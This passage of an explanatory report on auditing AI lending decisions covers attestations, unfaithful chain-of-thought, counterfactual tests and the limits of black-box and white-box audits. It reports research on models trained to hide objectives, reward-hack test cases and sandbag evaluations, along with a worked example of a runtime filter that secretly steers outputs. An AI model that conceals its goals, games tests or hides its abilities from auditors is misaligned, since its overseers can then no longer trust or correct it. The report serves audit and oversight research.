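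They do think that similar techniques can prove more than consistency, for example that a system ignores race in credit decisions. The lender could prove that its model never received the postcode, without anyone having to understand the weights. But the model might reproduce much of the same pattern from the applicant's employer or the branch she uses. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the legal scholar Kim (2017) raises a broader form of this objection to their article. She argues that bias often comes from social processes outside the code, so constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee its absence.

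### Filters and settings

All of these proofs depend on what the lender includes in f. Camargo argues that an audit has to cover the deployed system, not only the model, because software around the weights can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

Suppose that, for one application, the weights give "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" a probability of 0.4. Before the software picks a token, a filter can add a number to each token's score. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the score for "refuse" and subtracting ln 3 (about 1.10) from the score for "approve" doubles the probability of "refuse" to 0.8 and divides the probability of "approve" by three, to 0.2. In general, a filter can turn the model's probabilities P into any other probabilities Q by adding ln(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of each token w, as long as every token with a nonzero probability in Q also has one in P.

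The weights file is unchanged, so it still matches the commitment. If the lender applied this filter only in certain postcodes, a model that treated everyone alike would start to behave like model B, and an attestation that covered only the weights would not reveal the change.

Queries might reveal the pattern but not its source. Camargo proves that a model with a filter can have exactly the same output probabilities as a different model without one, which extends the same-output argument from single answers to whole distributions. A hidden instruction or a retrieved document could have a similar effect. The source may not matter to the applicant, but it affects who is responsible, because the vendor trained the weights and the lender may have added the filter.

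Camargo's remedy is a signed statement covering more of the system:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

The hashes cover the weights θ, the filters and other runtime policies I, the sampling settings S and the serving code C. The time is t and the signing key is K. The formula doesn't list the system instructions or the retrieved documents separately, but a deployment manifest Camargo proposes later in the paper does. An auditor would want all of them. The time matters because a provider can change a filter between the audit and the decision without changing the model's name.

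Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its answers this way, and filters can have legitimate uses, such as blocking abuse. A signed statement would establish only which filter ran. An authorised reviewer would still have to examine the filter to judge whether it is fair.

### How ready these tools are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Fifteen are "currently deployable", which means that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. The rating does not cover whether the technology is good enough for an audit.

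The proofs of execution mostly rank lower. Ansari rates trusted hardware as near-term, meaning about two to three years away. Zero-knowledge proofs and certificates tying each output to its input, the model's weights and the hardware used both "require R&D", meaning five to ten years. Such certificates are close to what the refused applicant would need.

The main exception is the signing of tool calls and reasoning, which Ansari rates as deployable now. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output so that their own systems can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where the text came from, and Ansari says the version that would let them do so is not yet in use. A second rater, who checked 7 of the 20 mechanisms, placed signing one step further from deployment. The two raters gave the same rating to five of the seven.

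Ansari also asks whom each mechanism would work against, and finds that the readiness ratings assume a cooperative deployer, an organisation that runs the system, follows its procedures and reports honestly. Against a state-level deployer, none of the 20 mechanisms is rated adequate and 17 are rated inadequate. A lender has fewer resources than a state, but even against a medium-capability deployer only trusted hardware and signing are rated adequate. The rating for trusted hardware also assumes that vendors make it available. Oddly, trusted hardware is rated adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a low-capability one, which should be easier to stop.

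In the loan case, the lender deploys the model, and the auditor checks the lender's conduct. The lender itself produces most of the evidence it could show an auditor today, such as its logs, settings and replays.

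## Stated reasons and how to test them

A log can also include reasons. The lender might save an explanation that the model wrote with its answer, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or an analysis that separate software produced afterwards. Each is evidence about what led to the refusal, but none of them records the model's computation.

### Where stated reasons come from

The simplest kind of stated reason is a rationale, a sentence or paragraph that accompanies the answer. A language model produces it like any other text, one token at a time. Nothing in that process checks the rationale against the model's internal calculations. If the model writes "refuse" first and the rationale second, the rationale can't have influenced the decision. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters may cite the debt ratio only because refusal letters usually do.

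A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is more likely to matter because each token depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the model still has the application as input, and the applicant's postcode can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

A lender that rents its model may never see the full chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give customers only summaries of it (Ekekezie 2026, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*), so the lender would also have to trust the summary. Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers give the full text to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

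Software can also generate an explanation after a decision is made. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the application, collects the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula might show that the ratio counted heavily towards refusal and the length of employment counted slightly towards approval. This formula is a second, simpler model that approximates the first for applicants similar to this one.

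SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for a decision among the features. It compares the applicant with a reference applicant, switches the features from one to the other in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. Take model B, which refuses applicants above 40% only in certain postcodes. Let f be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and suppose the reference applicant has a ratio of 30% and lives in a postcode where B approves everyone. The ratio's share of the refusal is

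½[f(43%, other) − f(30%, other)] + ½[f(43%, hers) − f(30%, hers)]

where "hers" and "other" are the two postcodes. For model B this comes to ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and the postcode gets the other half. That is a much better account than the letter gave. But if the reference applicant lives in the refused applicant's own postcode, the ratio gets the whole share and the postcode gets none. SHAP software usually averages over many reference applicants, so a lender could make the postcode disappear from the explanation by choosing them all from the same area.

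Both methods use only the model's answers. Models A and C reach the same answers in different ways, so each method would produce the same explanation for both models if given the same test inputs.

### Planted hints

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and a different test for each:

- The model has already settled on an answer, and the text is a plausible justification for it. Testers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
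- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. Testers alter or remove steps and check whether performance falls as expected.
- The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Testers paraphrase the text and check whether performance falls.

Most of the published figures come from tests that use planted cues, usually called hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. Unlike in the loan case, the researchers know what caused the change and can compare it with the stated reasons.

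The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the bias changed the models' answers without appearing in the explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of a faithful explanation. When further training made models rely on hints more, their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

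Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did.

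The result also depends heavily on which text an auditor checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a keyword can match a passing mention of the hint. Even so, a lender that saves only the final letter is probably discarding the more informative text.

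These rates depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so some of the gap between Anthropic's figures and Young's may come from differences in classification method. The rates also depend on the kind of hint: in a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

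Even the best of these rates doesn't help much with an individual letter. If the reasoning leaves out a decisive factor in one case in ten, an auditor reading a particular text can't tell whether it is one of them.

### When the model needs the reasoning

The planted-hint results may make reasoning text look less useful than it is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Other problems take more steps than a model can complete internally before it produces the next token, so it has to write out intermediate results and use them. Emmons and colleagues make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Davies and Bearman adopt it as their first condition for useful monitoring, that the text must be necessary for complex reasoning. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor can learn a great deal from reasoning text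 even when the text doesn't exactly match the internal computation.

Testers can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording passages. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

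This argument is weaker for the refusal, because a model can compare 43% with 40% without writing out any steps. The sentence "the ratio exceeds the limit" may have had no effect on the decision. If the model first had to calculate a self-employed applicant's income from two years of bank statements, its monthly totals would be better evidence of how it reached its decision. An auditor could change one total in the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether the final ratio changed.

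Reasoning text may also become less useful than it is now. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test doesn't rely on the model's account. The auditor changes one feature of the input, runs the model again, and sees whether the output changes. For the refused loan, the test would go as follows:

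1. Turn the stated reason into a prediction. If the debt ratio alone led to the refusal, changing her postcode should make no difference.
2. Fix the model version, the system instructions and the settings, so that nothing else changes between runs.
3. Run the original application several times and record how often the model refuses. A single run could be a fluke if the model samples its answers.
4. Change only the postcode and run the new version the same number of times.
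5. Compare the two refusal rates, using a threshold chosen in advance.
6. Repeat with the feature that the letter cites, and with a change that ought not to matter.

The results for a lender using model B with some randomness in its answers might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted: 43%, her postcode | 29 |
| 43%, a postcode where B approves | 2 |
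| 30%, her postcode | 0 |
| 43%, her postcode, fields in a different order | 28 |

The third row supports the letter, because a lower ratio would have got her the loan. The second row shows that a different postcode would have done so too. The last row makes it unlikely that the model changes its answer after every edit to the form. The letter therefore gives one real cause of the refusal but omits another, her postcode.

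Thirty runs are enough here because the difference is very large. When refusal rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two sets of 30 runs is about ±25 percentage points, so a postcode that raised the chance of refusal by 10 points would probably go undetected.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies this kind of test to many cases at once, in simulated hiring, university admissions and loan approvals. The loan task uses 2,500 synthetic applications. A factor counts as an unverbalised bias only if it has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The method measures significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose the lender changes the postcode in 500 applications and 60 decisions change, 45 from refusal to approval and 15 the other way. If the postcode had no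 systematic effect, the split should be about even, and one this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The method also uses a stricter threshold when testing many factors, because a few would otherwise look significant by chance.

### CHIVE

In planted-hint experiments, researchers know the cause because they put it there. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

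1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question for measuring how often the behaviour occurs, and that question stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. An investigating agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting a fresh batch of answers after each edit.
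4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

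Other edits helped to narrow down the cause.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, surrounding code removed | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

The mistake became more common as the names came closer to suggesting limits, and it remained when the agent removed the rest of the code. Gemma's individual steps were usually correct, but its summary contradicted them, so a reader who saw only the wrong answer might have blamed poor arithmetic.

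CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning that nobody had set up. A small Qwen model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, with the reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers, though the show was just as famous.

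An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting fees for running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigating model could do the work for less than a tenth of that price. A lender could afford to investigate every disputed refusal, and an outside auditor would only need to be able to submit altered applications.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, could help an agent predict the results of such edits. The agent received the original prompt, the model's answer and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It used either the text alone or the text and one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes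 them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

The table gives the scores for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predicting agent | Text alone | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
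| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them clearly worse. The results were similar for a small Qwen model. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 3 of 479 cases.

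In one example, Gemma made up a request for the streaming channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predicting agent wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. Without the descriptions, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

This negative result is significant but limited. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The experiment also let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the edit. An auditor who can resubmit the application doesn't need to predict the outcome. The result is more worrying for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because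 it had detected a test.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, although a study with planted hints had found some. Models trained to write full explanations instead produced confident, specific ones that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak models predict the outcome of an edit but misled strong ones.

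A lender might find *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) by Mayne and colleagues more encouraging. It reports that models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain classifications of structured, tabular data. A loan file is much closer to such data than to an open-ended conversation.

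### Tests inside a compliance workflow

Banks have to review large numbers of automated alerts about possible money laundering. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built counterfactual tests into a system for reviewing these alerts. A language model receives numbered items of evidence, such as transactions, customer details and bank policies. It recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and cites the evidence for each claim. A checker confirms that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match.

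The system then runs two kinds of test. The first makes a small, plausible change to the case, such as removing a link to a high-risk business, to see whether the assessment changes. The second removes a piece of evidence that the model cited as important and runs the model again. If the new rationale still relies on the missing evidence, or the recommendation doesn't change as it should, the cited evidence probably didn't influence the recommendation.

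| Measure | Model alone | With evidence and checker | With counterfactual tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Appropriate response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

The middle column is the most useful part of the table for an auditor. With evidence and a checker but no counterfactual tests, nearly all the citations were genuine, but the model responded appropriately to the loss of key evidence only 57% of the time. A reviewer who confirmed every citation would have missed this problem. The lender could run the same test by removing the debt figures from the applicant's file. If the model still refused her and cited a ratio of 43%, the letter's stated reason would be in serious doubt.

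The data behind the improvement from 57% to 76% were synthetic, though the main set came from a statistical model fitted to a real bank's records. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to a working bank. They don't name the language models. They also describe a test with irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, but don't report the result, so it is unclear how often such changes alter the system's recommendation.

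In the first kind of test, a separate rules engine or scoring model decides whether a change to the case is significant. A flipped result may reflect that separate system more than the language model. The extra runs also take time and money. Torres and colleagues suggest reserving the full process for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts and allowing one or two counterfactuals for each.

### Where a counterfactual test can mislead

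An edit can produce an application that no real person would submit. If the auditor changes only the postcode, the applicant may appear to live 400 kilometres from her employer, and the model may react to that inconsistency instead of the postcode. Torres and colleagues similarly warn that a change can be mathematically small but unrealistic.

Correlated features cause a related problem. A test that edits only the postcode will find no effect if the model relies on the applicant's bank branch or employer instead. The auditor could change the branch and employer along with the postcode, but then couldn't tell which of them mattered. Changing the postcode alone tests whether the model uses that field, while changing it along with the correlated features tests whether people from that area fare worse.

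Testing one feature at a time can also miss two causes when either alone is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a ratio above 40% and everyone in certain postcodes. An applicant at 43% in one of those postcodes would still be refused if the auditor changed only her ratio or only her postcode, so neither would appear to matter. Changing both would reveal that they do, but an application with 20 features has 190 pairs to try.

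Some outputs are too unstable to explain with a single edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial changes to the prompt. They excluded such cases from their main results, along with edits that altered several things at once. Their largest filter removed between a third and two-thirds of the proposed edits because the causes were too vague to state as a concrete mechanism. CHIVE's clearest examples therefore come from behaviour that was relatively easy to explain. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably wrong in part, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

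A successful test shows that the output depends on a feature, but not how the model uses it. Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. Renaming the parameters showed that the names caused Gemma's mistake, but not how Gemma used them. Similarly, the postcode test can't show whether the lender's model has a separate limit for her area, adds a penalty to her score, or uses the postcode as a rough guide to her future income.

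## What repeated queries reveal and what access to the internals adds

A counterfactual test can explain one refusal, but a regulator usually also wants to know how the lender's model treats everyone, including people who haven't applied yet. Any answer to that is a behaviour claim, which a gate can't check. An auditor with query access can send the model thousands of applications, but not every application it might receive.

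### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an auditor sends the model n applications chosen at random and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. An auditor would need three million tests without a failure to lower that upper limit to one in a million.

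Random tests are also likely to miss a fault with a rare trigger. Suppose the model refuses everyone who works for one employer, and 1 applicant in 100,000 works there. The chance that 3,000 random applications include at least one such applicant is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 300,000 applications, and would then have to notice that one refusal among many was wrong.

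The rule holds only if the test applications resemble the ones the lender will receive and each test is independent, so 3,000 small variations on 30 applications don't count as 3,000 tests. The auditor also has to recognise every failure, and the model has to behave the same way during and after the audit.

An auditor who knows which inputs to test can do much better than this. Suppose model B refuses applicants with ratios above 40% in 30 of 100 postcodes. The auditor submits an application with a 43% ratio under two different postcodes chosen at random. The two answers will differ about 42% of the time, so the chance that ten such pairs all miss the pattern is about 4 in 1,000. Twenty queries are enough only because the auditor already suspected postcodes and chose a ratio at which they matter.

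### An audit with nothing but queries

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could come up with those suspicions. They trained eight models, ranging from logistic regressions to small neural networks, on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model used 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months.

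Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- In some copies, the predicted risk was too low for a particular group of patients. A patient in that group with a 50% risk would get a prediction of about 27%.
- In others, an established risk factor worked backwards, so that, for example, older patients appeared safer.
- The rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

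GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, through a tool that returned only predictions. It did not know which models had planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes and used the tool 12 times. Each use could query many invented patients at once.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

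A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. The script had an advantage because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, but their prompt to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds. The study therefore doesn't show what a language model would find without being told what kinds of flaw to expect, though the ability to work without that guidance is the main reason to use one instead of a script.

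GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had chosen a rule in advance for checking each report against the model, and expected at most 10% of reports to fail. Of the 1,089 reports they could check with this rule, 60% failed. After seeing this result, they sorted the failures by cause.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed, because the effect was real but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
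| Failed, but true for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed, and not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports were therefore trivial rather than invented, but they would still be a nuisance to read. In 68 of the 69 runs where GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first, which helps the reader. But it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, and in 11 of those runs the first item wasn't in the model. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each report against the model before a person reads it. An auditor can do this with more queries.

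They also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws. With the weights, its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, up only slightly from 94.7%. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), used simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights. Language models with a calculation tool also did as well without the weights as with them in that study, and about as well as carefully designed scripts.

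### Why a language model is harder to audit this way

The stroke models have 25 named inputs, 21 of which are yes-or-no questions. These inputs form only 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, so a program can search for a flaw that depends on two or three conditions. By contrast, a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and nobody has a list of the features that might matter.

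The stroke models' answers are also easier to compare. Each is an exact number, so the auditor can detect a shift in risk too small to change any decision. A language model returns text, which may vary between runs and has to be interpreted. A language model might also detect that it is being audited, which the stroke models' formulas can't do.

How easily an auditor could find a rule in the lender's model by querying it depends on the model's inputs. If the model takes 20 fields from a form and returns a score, an auditor could search it much as Liu and Yang's script searched the stroke models, and should find a postcode rule quickly. If it reads bank statements and letters from applicants, a particular phrase might trigger a refusal, and no list of fields would include that phrase.

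### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI models were mostly limited to queries. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones are relevant, and their results depend on those guesses.

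White-box access lets auditors look for failures with less guessing. They can calculate gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the model's calculation, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back a harmful ability that the developer had tried to remove.

Auditors can also look for information that the model would need to misbehave. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for flattery in the chatbot's answers, but one with access to the activations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can do this, the chatbot probably isn't adapting to the difference. An auditor could similarly test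 whether a probe can recover the applicant's postcode from the activations of the lender's model. A failed probe would be reassuring, though it might be too simple to find the information.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. This may be the most useful kind of access for the lender's auditor. If the training data showed that loan officers used to refuse people from certain postcodes, the auditor would know which pairs of applications to send.

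Developers worry that auditors might leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run programs on a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy it, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

Their paper surveys earlier research and doesn't compare auditors who have different kinds of access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a hidden objective that involved reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu write that teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data.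 That supports giving auditors more access, but a comparison of four teams can't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

### Testing the auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if at least one guess was right.

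The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were all black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
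| Prefilling | The model has to continue from an opening chosen for it | 51.6% |

When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, its success rate fell to about 35%, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

The white-box tools did worse. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models then often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

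Sometimes a white-box tool found useful evidence that the agent couldn't interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the same tool drew the agent's attention to regulation, and the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With the helper model, text completion and prefilling each revealed that bias in 15 of 16 runs.

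These results cover only particular tools, used by a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the success rates don't measure false accusations. An ordinary customer may not be able to use all the "black-box" tools, since a vendor's interface might not accept raw text or a forced opening. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

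In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested human auditors in a harder game. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the other three had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to question the models and read their activations, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

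| Model | What it did | Auditors' suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly, but they suspected it most strongly on a task where it wasn't sandbagging. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but misclassified Oak, so they finished with 2 of 5 correct. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

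The auditors misjudged Cedar because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Probes for signs of deception in the activations flagged one of the sandbagging models. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked best. A single correct example of a task was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at their full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking task, but later analysis suggests it would have exposed the sandbagging there. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from only one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

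Both experiments used language models deliberately trained to conceal something. A lender's model that picked up a postcode pattern from old decisions would not have been trained to hide it, so ordinary matched pairs would probably expose it. The experiments are more relevant if the vendor has something to hide.

### Claims that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu, of the AI lab Lexsi Labs, think behavioural tests can't settle some questions, however well auditors run them. In their May 2026 paper, they sort claims by the evidence each requires.

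| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or on how far small changes affect the model | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

One successful demonstration proves that a model can do something, but an audit that finds no hidden objective doesn't prove that the model has none, because the model may have concealed one throughout. Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that such properties are absent, although outside auditors can mostly only query the model. Their survey covers 21 such documents, but they checked only four against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

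Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests and probabilities, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that advanced AI lacks the limits that physics and chemistry place on how an aircraft or a drug can fail. They add that engineers know most of those aircraft and drug failures well.

Their reasoning is sound if the claim is that something is entirely absent, because it applies the same-output argument to a whole audit. But it doesn't follow that evidence from the internals would settle the matter, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods based on the internals aren't yet mature enough to do so on their own.

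The measured failures are serious. White-box tools lowered the success rate on many AuditBench models, double negatives set off the probes in the sandbagging game, and the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested didn't improve predictions of how edits would change a model's behaviour. A tool that finds no hidden objective might be unable to read the part of the model where the objective is, so, much as before, the auditor can't be sure that there isn't one.

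Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, such a probe would flag about 11 of every 1,000, and 10 of those would be honest.

Finding internal activity related to a topic also doesn't show that the activity affected the answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were active while a small model considered moral dilemmas. About 5% of the entries they kept had ethics-related labels. They warn that neither this share nor a neuron's high rank shows how much the activity contributed to the answer. To find out, someone has to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

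That kind of intervention could distinguish model A from model C, which an auditor can't do with queries. An auditor who located model C's two equal limits could raise one of them and see that only some applicants were affected. In a large neural network, finding the limits would be the hard part.

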